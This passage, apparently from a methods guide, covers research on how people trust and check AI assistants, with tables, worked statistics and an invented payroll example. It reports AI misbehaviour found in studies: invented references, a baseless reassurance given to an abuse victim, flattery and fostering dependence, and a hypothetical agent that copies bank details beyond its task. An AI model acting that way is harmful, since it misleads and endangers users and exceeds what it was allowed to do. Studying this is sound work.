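A successful check can also lead people to stop checking. One participant doubted a quotation, looked for it in the paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant then accepted the next two quotations without looking them up. The first check should arguably have led to more checking, because a quotation that joins parts of two sentences without showing the break is inaccurate.

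Several of the participants' methods failed at least once:

| Check | What it could establish | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot for its sources | Where a claim came from | After three requests, one participant had invented references in a convincing academic format |
| Opening a link | That the source exists | One link led to a missing page and another to the wrong page |
| Searching a paper for the chatbot's words | That the paper makes the claim | The chatbot had reworded the passage |
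| Reading a source's title or label | That the source is relevant | Some titles sounded relevant to the question but the papers were not, and one tool wrongly labelled a paper a systematic review |

Searching outside the chatbot took more work but was more reliable. The participant with the invented references discovered this way that one of them didn't exist. Most participants used ChatGPT-4o, and current assistants probably invent fewer references, but a real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

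The seriousness of a question also affects whether people check. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, had 27 people look up whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, along with a question of their own. The more serious the concern, the more likely people were to say they would verify the answer elsewhere. Fifteen said they used information from AI tools as a starting point for further searches, even though many were sceptical of the tools. Relying on AI tools in this way, without much trust, is fairly safe as long as people do the further searches.

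In a study by Wardle and colleagues, about half the participants trusted an answer partly because it matched what they had seen or heard before. One said the information was "echoing what I saw already". But everyone used Google first, then ChatGPT, then the voice assistant Alexa, so the later tools had more earlier answers to match. The researchers asked people directly whether they trusted the information and did not record their screens, so the study is better evidence of what people intend to do than of what they do when nobody asks.

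### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) counted how often people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from the chatbot, three of them right and three wrong. For some participants the chatbot was neutral, and for others it was warm, with emojis and friendly remarks. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

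Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI website on every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so on some questions but not others. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such a site. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference, presumably because the wrong answers didn't look wrong. People were more likely to search when they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot.

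Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing trust in chatbots largely determines whether they check. But they measured trust after the task, when people who checked might already have found several errors. Some of the link between low trust and frequent checking could therefore exist because checking lowered trust. This explains the two extreme groups less well, because many people must have started checking, or not checking, on the first question.

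People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This probably reflects the choice of questions more than the value of web searches. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm the mistake. Ruth has an easier task when she looks up a sick-pay rate, because one official page gives the definitive answer.

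People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance, so there is little reason to think warmth works specifically on wrong answers. The effect was also not significant for all answers combined. Warmth may increase reliance a little, although earlier experiments found that it didn't reliably increase trust.

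### Trusting a system without accepting every answer

People can trust a system and still check its answers. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Overall, the users considered the app trustworthy, partly because a respected ornithology laboratory at Cornell University had developed it. Yet many accepted an identification only after comparing their photo with reference pictures, looking for the bird they had heard or asking a more experienced birder. Some disregarded any identification they couldn't confirm.

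These users were most doubtful when the app named a rare bird, which is sensible even with a very good app. Suppose that 99 of every 100 birds of a certain appearance at a site are a common species and one is a rare lookalike, and that the app tells them apart correctly 95% of the time. If it names the rare species, the chance that it is right is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

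The user can therefore trust the app in general and still be right to doubt this answer. Ruth might likewise trust the assistant on sick pay but check its answer when it says a baker qualifies under an unusual exception.

Other users didn't check because they couldn't. One beginner thought the app had been perfect so far but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." If an observer sees no checks, they should find out whether the user thought checking was unnecessary or didn't know how to do it.

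Some participants also said they would not use the app in imagined situations with higher stakes, such as helping a vet identify a sick bird. One reason was that a bird the vet couldn't recognise would probably be difficult for the app too. The study relied only on active users' accounts of their own behaviour, so it can't show how often they actually checked or why other people gave up on the app.

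### Regular users of AI for emotional support

Checking is harder when a question has no answer to look up. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used AI such as ChatGPT or Claude for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a diary form after these conversations, recording why they had turned to the AI, how they felt and what had influenced their trust. They then gave interviews of 25 to 75 minutes. The study collected 92 diary entries and 75 chats, which came from 22 participants.

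From the interviews and diaries, the researchers put together an account of how trust had developed:

| Phase | People who described it (of 24) | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Initial beliefs | 12 | Doubting that a machine could give emotional support, or feeling that AI was here to stay |
| Expanding use | 9 | Moving from practical questions to personal ones, sometimes by accident |
| Checking credibility | 11 | Comparing advice with what an expert had told them, or looking at sources |
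| Learning to shape responses | 17 | Rewriting prompts, giving more background and telling the AI how to reply |
| Picturing an "artificial human" | 22 | Feeling as if they were talking to a person while knowing it was a machine |
| Sense of control | 21 | Leading the conversation and judging the advice for themselves |
| Habit and closeness | 11 | Using it more often, and in some cases coming to see it as a companion |

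One participant at first asked ChatGPT factual questions and saw no point in sharing feelings with a robot. Another came to trust an answer because it was "almost similar to what the doctor told me". A third felt "unseen" by the AI's replies, changed the prompt and felt more seen the next time. By the last phase, one participant described picking up the phone and starting a conversation automatically, without thinking much about the subject.

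The counts show how many people mentioned each thing, not how many went through the phases in this order. Nobody observed the earlier phases, because participants were already regular users when the diary began and had to reconstruct how their trust had started. People who had tried AI for emotional support and stopped were not in the study, and the researchers excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. The account is useful for choosing interview questions, but establishing the sequence would take a study of new users.

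The motives for continuing are easier to establish, because people recorded them in diaries soon after each conversation. Of the 24 people, 22 reported feeling better during or after conversations, for example calmer or more motivated. All 24 valued the convenience, and 17 felt safer from judgement or gossip than with other people. These experiences can make a habit rewarding whether or not the advice is sound. Thirteen people also worried about misleading or inappropriate replies, and 12 about flattery, dependence or isolation.

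### Is feeling in control evidence of being in control?

Participants did control some things. They could choose the subject, end the conversation and ignore the advice. When one of them asked the AI to write less, it replied in a few words. They were also the best judges of whether a conversation had made them feel better.

But controlling how a system replies does not make its answers correct. One participant liked the AI because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Ruth could likewise tell her assistant to answer in two sentences and always state the sick-pay rate. It would do so, and she would feel that she understood it, but the rate could still be last year's. Shaping replies can even make mistakes harder to notice if the user removes the hedges or objections that might have prompted a check.

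The chats also show how much the AI helped direct the conversations. Its messages averaged 266 words, while the participants' averaged 38. In 42 of the 75 chats, it asked a personal question within its first three messages, although a few participants had set it up to act like a therapist. It confidently proposed solutions to 11 people and reminded 12 that it was always available. One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The AI claimed that it had seen many people in the same situation and that none had been found by their abusers. It had no basis for that reassurance, and someone who relied on it could come to harm.

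Participants' sense of control is therefore weak evidence that they could have caught such an error. The evidence is stronger if they can point to advice they rejected, explain what was wrong with it and show that they acted differently as a result. Volpato and colleagues point out that familiarity can feel like trust even when a person has never weighed the risks. An interviewer can try to tell the two apart by picking a piece of advice from a recent chat and asking, "What did you do with this?" and "What would have made you ignore it?" A participant who has judged the advice can usually answer the second question, while someone who has only grown used to the system may struggle to.

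### Six months with coding assistants

Programmers can test much of what an AI gives them, which might help them settle on a sensible amount of checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of professional software engineers in October 2024, repeated in April 2025. Ninety-five people answered both times. They rated whether they spent more or less time reviewing code when they used an AI assistant, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more).

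The average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.16 among the 88 people in this analysis, which wasn't a reliable change. But the average doesn't show that 35 people gave a higher rating than before and 20 gave a lower one. One engineer recalled working "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another was spending more time on whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

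These ratings don't show who had become more careful. Someone may spend longer on reviews because the assistant produces more code, and some ratings will have changed by chance. By the second survey, 82% of participants were also using a different combination of assistants. An engineer who had switched to a more accurate assistant could reasonably check it less.

### When checking less makes sense

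A check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If it always finds an error, that means checking whenever

chance of an error > cost of the check / cost of a missed error.

Suppose Ruth needs two minutes to check a sick-pay figure, and a wrong one takes 200 minutes to put right. She should check if more than 1% of such figures are wrong. If a clumsy sentence in a letter would take her only five minutes to deal with, spending two minutes checking each letter is worthwhile only if more than 40% of letters contain one. She can therefore stop checking letters fairly soon and still be right to check every pay figure for months.

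She learns the error rate mainly by checking. Suppose the assistant gives her 50 pay figures a week and 2% are wrong. If she checks all of them, she will find about one error a week. If she checks one in ten at random, she will make 50 checks in ten weeks, and the chance that she finds no errors at all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In that case, about nine wrong figures will have gone into the payroll unnoticed. She will feel more confident than when she started, and checking less will seem justified, partly because she checked too few figures to find the errors.

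### Trusting agents that act

Some AI systems, known as agents, can take actions as well as answer. A coding agent can run commands, change files and send data over the internet, and it may ask the user's permission first. These actions can do damage that doesn't show in the finished work. If Ruth's assistant could open the payroll system, it might write a good letter to one baker after copying everyone's bank details into a shared folder.

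In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, so careful code reviewers were only slightly more careful about actions. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected tools.

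The 61% may overstate the problem, because it would include a developer who scrutinised six of the survey's seven types of action but routinely allowed web access. About half of all respondents also limited what their agents could reach, which makes some approvals less risky. But developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they made up for it with more safeguards. Only 20% of respondents kept or examined a log of what their agents had done.

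Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The reason is unclear, but some may have been describing their own careless practices. Someone who talks knowledgeably to an interviewer about the risks may not be checking for them.

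The survey ran only once and relied on developers' self-reports, so it can't show whether approval becomes more casual over time. Usage records are more informative. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from approving each step to supervising the whole job. Researchers would have to count both approvals and interruptions to see this change, because either count alone would suggest that users had simply become more careless or more cautious.

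### Counting checks over time

Researchers need to count checks as well as ask about them to follow such changes. In the experiment with the warm and neutral chatbots, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked answers under certain conditions, but only 54 opened ordinary websites for some questions and not others. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people could also check with another AI tool. Still, many people who describe themselves as selective may check nearly always or hardly ever.

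The researcher should decide beforehand what counts as a check. Opening a page is easy to log, but it doesn't show that the participant read the page. For Ruth, a check might mean comparing a figure with an official table, redoing a calculation or asking the accountant. Only some of this happens on a screen, so a brief diary has to cover the rest. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension that let participants delete pages from the record, which protects their privacy but can remove records of checks.

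The count then has to be divided by the number of answers the participant used, separately for each kind of task. Otherwise a change in the work can look like a change in habits:

| | Checked in week 1 | Checked in week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay figures | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Letters | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 |
| All answers | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Ruth's overall checking rate has fallen by 20 percentage points because she now asks for more letters, but she is exactly as careful as before with each kind of task. The researcher should also note any update to the assistant and have an expert mark a sample of its answers at both times. If Ruth checks fewer pay figures because fewer are wrong, her trust may be better calibrated than it was. If she checks fewer even though the error rate hasn't changed, she has probably become complacent.

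A workable plan for payroll staff is to hold a session in week 1, log their use of the system and have them keep a diary for two weeks, then repeat the logging and the diary before a final session in week 12. Anyone who learns about the prepared errors in the first debriefing will look for them in the next session. One solution is to show the flawed answers to a random half of the participants in week 1 and to the other half in week 12. Each person then sees them only once, and the researcher can compare newcomers with experienced users. The researcher should never plant errors in the real payroll.

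Repeat visits can also show whether participants made the checks they postponed. Whenever a participant says "I'll look that up later", the researcher writes down the AI's claim and asks about it at the next visit. If the participant never made most of these checks, their intentions were a poor guide to how much they relied on the AI.

In the interview, it's best to ask for an estimate before showing the log: "Of the last ten pay figures you used, how many did you check?" The participant can then go through the ten and explain what they did with each. A large gap between the estimate and the log suggests that the participant has stopped noticing the decision, as one would expect of a habit. Such habits are also easy to miss in think-aloud sessions, since Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see most quick decisions not to check. Other useful questions are "What did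 you check in the first week that you don't check now?" and "Do you remember what made you stop?" Participants may reconstruct the answer to the second question rather than remember it, so the researcher should compare it with the diary from that time.

For an agent, the log should record each action it asked to take, whether the participant opened the details, what they decided, and any later interruption. Approval speed is hard to interpret without the details of the request, because two seconds may be enough for a familiar request to open a calendar. In the final session, the researcher can give the agent a copy of the payroll with invented staff and have it request one permission the task doesn't require, such as emailing the whole staff list. A participant who reads the finished letter line by line but approves that request has checked the agent's writing and overlooked what it was about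 to do.

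## How to turn transcripts into an account of trust paths

Interviewing and observing twelve payroll clerks for 90 minutes each produces 18 hours of recordings, plus screen logs, trust ratings and perhaps diaries. From these, the researcher has to work out what each clerk noticed, in what order, and how it changed what they would leave to the assistant. The most striking remarks are not enough, because participants talk most about what surprises them and may say nothing when they stop checking.

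### From recording to path

The researcher first puts the speech, the screen log and the ratings on one timeline. The recorder and the logging software often run on different clocks, so the researcher needs an event that appears in both, such as the participant's first click. Each row covers one decision and records the question, the answer, what the participant said, what they did with the answer, and any rating that followed. If participants rate their trust after every second answer, each rating belongs to two rows.

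Next, the researcher marks each point where the participant changed how much work they left to the system. A simple scale is enough, recording whether the participant did each kind of task themselves, used the assistant's answer after checking it, or used it unchecked. It's best to mark these changes before looking at the ratings, since a researcher who has just seen a rating fall will tend to find a change in behaviour around the same point.

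For each change, the researcher goes back to the participant's previous decision on that kind of task and lists every cue in between, noting whether the participant mentioned it or it only appeared on the screen. If there was no cue, the researcher should record that. The researcher should also code some moments when nothing changed, to see whether the same cues came before them. Suppose tidy formatting came before eight of the ten occasions on which clerks began to leave more to the assistant, and before 24 of 30 decisions at which they left it the same amount as before. The proportion is 80% in both cases, so these counts give no evidence that formatting led the clerks to rely more on the assistant.

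Someone then judges whether each cue was good evidence of the assistant's reliability at that task, preferably without seeing what the participant did next.

In this invented extract, Dev, who does payroll at the sister company, tries the assistant for the first time while thinking aloud.

| Turn | Dev's words | Cue | Strength of evidence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ruth says it's fine for the rules. Let's see what it'd pay Callum, he's seventeen." | A colleague's opinion | Weak, since Ruth employs nobody under eighteen | Compares the figure with his own table |
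| 2 | "Yep, that's what I've got." | A right answer that he could verify | Fair for ordinary cases, but only one answer | Uses the next two pay figures unchecked |
| 3 | "Oh, it's put his breaks in as well. It knows its stuff." | Detail he hadn't asked for | Weak, because he doesn't know whether the detail is right | Copies the breaks into the rota unchecked |
| 4 | "Hang on, Aisha turned eighteen in March. I told it that." | An error he recognised | Strong evidence that it can overlook a birthday | Works out her pay by hand, and the next person's |
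| 5 | "It's said sorry, and now it's right." | An apology and a corrected figure | Weak, because he had just pointed out the mistake | Uses the next figure after checking it |
| 6 | "I'll let it do letters. Pay for the young ones, I'd always check." | For letters, none in the session | None for letters | States an intention but does nothing yet |

To draw Dev's path, the researcher plots time along the bottom and the three levels up the side, draws a separate line for each kind of task, and writes the cue at each step. For young people's pay, the line goes from checked to unchecked, down to working by hand, and back to checked. Dev was checking at both the start and the end, at first because he knew nothing about the assistant and later because he had seen it make a mistake. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) makes a similar point about ratings: two people can have the same level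 of trust at one moment while their trust is changing in different ways.

The extract also shows that Dev took his greatest risk at turn 3, when he accepted a rule because the assistant had volunteered it. Nothing later in the session prompted him to go back to it. The error at turn 4 made him more careful about pay, but he never checked the breaks in the rota.

The researcher can then compare the paths and look for cues that tend to come before similar changes. They should also look for people who don't fit each pattern. Suppose nine of the 12 clerks notice a pay error, and six of those nine go back to working by hand. The other three carry on as before, and say in the replay that they could fix such a mistake before payday. The researcher might conclude that clerks take a task back when they can't easily correct the system's errors. That is a better account than "errors reduce trust", but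 the researcher devised it to fit these nine clerks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

### Three ways of coding

The categories so far, such as "used unchecked", were chosen in advance. A fixed codebook does the same for everything the study counts. *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* explains that this approach assumes the patterns exist in the data and careful methods can find them, though never perfectly. Each code needs more than a name. In *Perceptions and Awareness of Healthcare Professionals Regarding FAIR Data Principles*, a study of focus groups in Saudi Arabia, every code had a definition of 50 to 75 words, rules for what to include and exclude, and example quotations. For a code called "notices an error", the rules might include a participant saying "that's last year's rate" but exclude one who changes a correct figure after misreading it.

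In reflexive thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, the researcher reads the transcripts closely, codes them, and builds themes from the codes through interpretation. As *Participant experiences with a text message and contingency management intervention* summarises their view, themes are constructed and not already present in the data. A theme in this sense is more than a topic such as "errors". It might be that clerks treat their own sense of what looks wrong as a form of checking.

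Grounded theory is meant for building an explanation. The researcher analyses the first few sessions before running more, then chooses the next participants to challenge the explanation so far. If the first four clerks all took a task back after an error, the researcher would look for clerks who can correct errors easily. Sessions continue until new ones no longer change the explanation. Because the participants and often the questions change along the way, it is risky to compare counts from early and late sessions.

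A codebook suits the columns for cues and behaviour, because another researcher should be able to mark the same changes. Reflexive analysis suits the question of what relying on the assistant meant to a clerk. Grounded theory is a good choice when nobody yet has a plausible explanation to test. Researchers can combine methods if they say which claims rest on which method, but published studies don't always make this clear. In *We'll have to see how it works*, an interview study of people who work on AI in healthcare, two researchers agreed on a shared codebook, and the paper describes this as in line with Braun and Clarke's reflexive method.

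### What agreement between coders shows

With a fixed codebook, two people usually code some of the same passages separately, and the study reports how far they agreed. Suppose they sort 50 passages by whether the clerk was reacting to an answer's content or to its manner. They agree on 40, or 80%. But they would agree on some passages even if they ignored the text. If each coder uses each code for half the passages, chance alone would produce agreement on (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

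kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The coders achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

The correction matters most when one code is rare. Suppose both coders choose "content" for 45 of the 50 passages and again agree on 40. Chance agreement is now (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%, and kappa is about −0.11. All 40 agreements must be on "content", so the coders never agreed that a clerk was reacting to manner. Reporting only "80% agreement" would hide this, and a single kappa for many codes can hide it too. This is one reason to report a kappa for each code, as *Identifying and resolving ethical challenges related to the enrollment of black individuals* did for its six themes.

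The ten disagreements are more useful than the score. If several concern remarks like "it showed its working", the coders should specify in the codebook whether such remarks count as content or manner. They should then measure their agreement again on new passages, since they have already discussed the old ones.

Braun and Clarke reject agreement scores such as kappa for reflexive analysis. If a theme is the researcher's interpretation, a second coder may agree only because they had the same training, or disagree because they noticed something valuable. Braun and Clarke would therefore use a colleague to question the interpretation, not to confirm it. This is a fair reason to leave kappa out of a reflexive study, but readers still need enough of the transcript to see how the researcher got from the words to the theme. The argument also doesn't cover a claim that "most participants" relied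 on tone, because that is a count, and another coder should be able to reproduce it.

### Testing a theory of stages

Similar paths may suggest that trust develops in stages. The best-known theory of this kind comes from research on couples. In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust begins with predictability, when a partner behaves consistently. Next comes dependability, when the partner is seen as a reliable person, and finally faith, which is confidence that goes beyond the evidence. They examined this by surveying established couples, a method that can show that people distinguish the three but not which came first. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel now calls the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary, and says there is still little research on how trust develops.

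Bonnie Muir applied the idea to machines in 1987 and developed it further in 1994. According to Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir expected the same order, with operators first finding a machine's actions consistent, then relying on the machine as a whole, and then expecting it to cope with situations they hadn't seen. Muir and Moray tested this in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) with a simulated milk pasteurising plant, where operators could control the pumps by hand or leave them on automatic.

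Contrary to their prediction, faith was the best predictor of overall trust in the plant early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. But the same paper reports that, with a few exceptions, operators' trust changed very little with experience, so the plant is a poor place to look for stages in the growth of trust.

Later experiments found yet another order. Lee rebuilt the plant and had 12 students in Japan run it, but excluded three whose plants crashed. Dependability was the best predictor at all four points examined. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports two further experiments in which dependability came first and predictability and faith came later. The order may have changed because people have become more used to automation. Lee's students left the pumps on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original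 study, though this may also be because they found manual control hard.

A simpler explanation for dependability's success is the wording of the questions. Lee measured dependability by asking operators how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", and overall trust by asking how far they trusted the pump. Those are nearly the same question, so the answers were bound to correlate.

A deeper problem with this line of research is that the best predictor of trust at a given time need not be the ground that formed first. Suppose three operators all rate a pump's predictability at 6 out of 7 after one session. Their ratings for faith are 2, 4 and 6, and for overall trust 3, 4 and 5. Faith predicts their trust perfectly, while predictability can't predict it at all because all three gave it the same rating. Yet all three may have found the pump predictable well before they had any faith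 in it.

To establish the order of stages, researchers have to follow the same people from before their first use and measure each supposed stage separately and often. They should define in advance what counts as reaching a stage, then count how many people go through the stages in the predicted order. Three stages can occur in six orders. If all six were equally likely, about two people in 12 would follow the predicted order by luck, and the chance of five or more doing so would be about 4%.

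The researcher must also check that the session didn't create the stages. If every clerk meets the first error in the second answer, they may all seem to pass from optimism to doubt there. Presenting the cues in different orders to randomly chosen groups would show whether the sequence comes from the users or the script. An account that regular users reconstruct from memory, like the phases in the study of emotional support by Volpato and colleagues, can suggest an order to test but can't confirm it.

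The record should include people's interpretations as well as events. In a later study that followed couples for two years, Rempel found that trust rose or fell depending on whether people credited their partner with good motives, even after bad behaviour. Similarly, two clerks who see the same error may follow different trust paths because one thinks the assistant misread the question and the other thinks it made the figure up.

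### Do participants know why they trusted a system?

The most serious challenge to this procedure is that people may be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

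They also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to make one cord swing. Many people solved the problem soon after Maier casually set a cord in motion, but fewer than a third of them mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, yet all of them credited that hint instead of the swinging cord.

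Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would. A clerk who accepted an answer because it was confidently worded might therefore say that it "made sense", which is a respectable reason for accepting it.

More recent work is more encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent and then say how much each of nine features had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the true weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between stated and true weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, but only 0.57 when the choices were between films. Participants also estimated their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices,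 so they weren't just guessing as an outsider would.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the features of the homes were listed on the screen and were obvious things to care about, while few people expect the position of a stocking to matter. Nisbett and Wilson say that people report accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. They also admit to choosing situations where they thought people would be wrong. Dev's account of the missed birthday is therefore probably right, but there is less reason to believe him if he says that the assistant's tone made no difference.

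The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help trust researchers much, because they usually want to know what caused the decision.

Better interviewing can help. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice, sometimes while looking at the face they had rejected. In the original, people missed about 80% of these swaps and explained a choice they had never made. Petitmengin and colleagues swapped three photos for each participant and held an interview before showing one of them. The interviewer took the participant back to the moment of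 choosing and asked what they had seen and felt and how they had proceeded, without asking why. Participants caught 80% of the swaps that followed an interview, but did about as badly as people in the original experiment on the others. This suggests that "What were you looking at when the figure came up?" is a better opening than "Why did you trust it?", though it doesn't show that participants had found their true reasons, because dwelling on the choice may have fixed the face in their memory.

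Even after a good interview, the researcher should treat a participant's stated reason as a hypothesis. An experiment can test it by changing only the cue the participant named, much as Kim and colleagues did with explanations and sources after watching people use ChatGPT.

### Small samples, tidy memories and acceptance rates

Twelve interviews are useful for finding trust paths, but they can't show how common each path is. If one clerk in ten follows a particular path, 12 sessions have a 72% chance of including at least one such clerk, and 22 sessions have a 90% chance. If three of 12 clerks stop checking after one right answer, the true share among similar clerks could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, even if the researcher had picked the 12 at random. Once the researcher knows what a path looks like, they can use a larger survey or usage logs to count how many people follow it.

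Participants also misremember their earlier opinions as matching their current ones. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had chosen to do so changed their minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A clerk who ends the session wary of the assistant may sincerely say, "I was never sure about it", after rating it 6 out of 7 at the start. The researcher can avoid this error by dating each change from the ratings and the log rather than the interview. The mismatch is also worth reporting, because the clerk will probably tell colleagues the remembered version.

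Researchers also often mistake acceptance for trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise studies that do this with programmers who accept AI-written code, some of them by employees of companies that want more people to use such tools. Like Ruth with her payday figure, many developers doubt the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway. Even if acceptance did measure trust, a high rate wouldn't show that the trust was appropriate, so a company that set out to raise it might just be spreading insecure code.

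Software researchers seldom say what they mean by trust, which adds to the difficulty. Baltes and colleagues found that 58 of 2,670 recent papers in leading outlets mentioned trust in the title or abstract. In separate, small samples, only one of 13 software engineering papers cited the definition by Mayer and colleagues, whereas 20 of 24 information systems papers built on some established model.

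Acceptance is still worth recording in its own column, as in Dev's table, but trust needs to be assessed by other means. For example, when a clerk accepts a figure in a hurry, the interviewer can ask, "What would you have done with an hour to spare?"

### A checklist for judging a published study

Few studies will do well on every line of this table, and not all of them need to. The lines on frequency and cause don't apply to a study of 12 people that is meant only to describe how they judged an assistant.

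| Question | Good sign | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What does the study mean by trust? | It gives a definition and names the task | It uses "trust" for the share of answers people accepted |
| Did participants have anything to lose? | Mistakes cost them money, time or effort | They judged imaginary cases with nothing at stake |
| When did it measure trust? | Before any output, then several times | Once, at the end |
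| Does it say whether the trust was warranted? | An expert checked the answers participants saw | It calls trust "too high" without knowing which answers were right |
| Who ran the sessions? | People with no visible link to the product | The developers, or someone who praised the system first |
| Can readers see the interview questions? | Yes, and they don't suggest an answer | The paper describes only the topics |
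| How does it link cues to changes in trust? | It also looks at moments when nothing changed | It relies on a few vivid quotations |
| Does the coding suit the claims? | Agreement for each code if it counts things, or a clear trail from words to themes if it interprets them | One overall score, or a count with no second coder |
| What about people who didn't fit? | It describes them and revises the account | Every quotation supports the main finding |
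| Does it claim that trust develops in stages? | It followed new users and counted individual paths | It surveyed experienced users once, or compared group averages |
| Does it claim that a cue caused trust? | An experiment changed that cue alone | Participants said so |
| Does it say how common something is? | The sample is large and resembles the users in question | It gives percentages from a dozen interviews |
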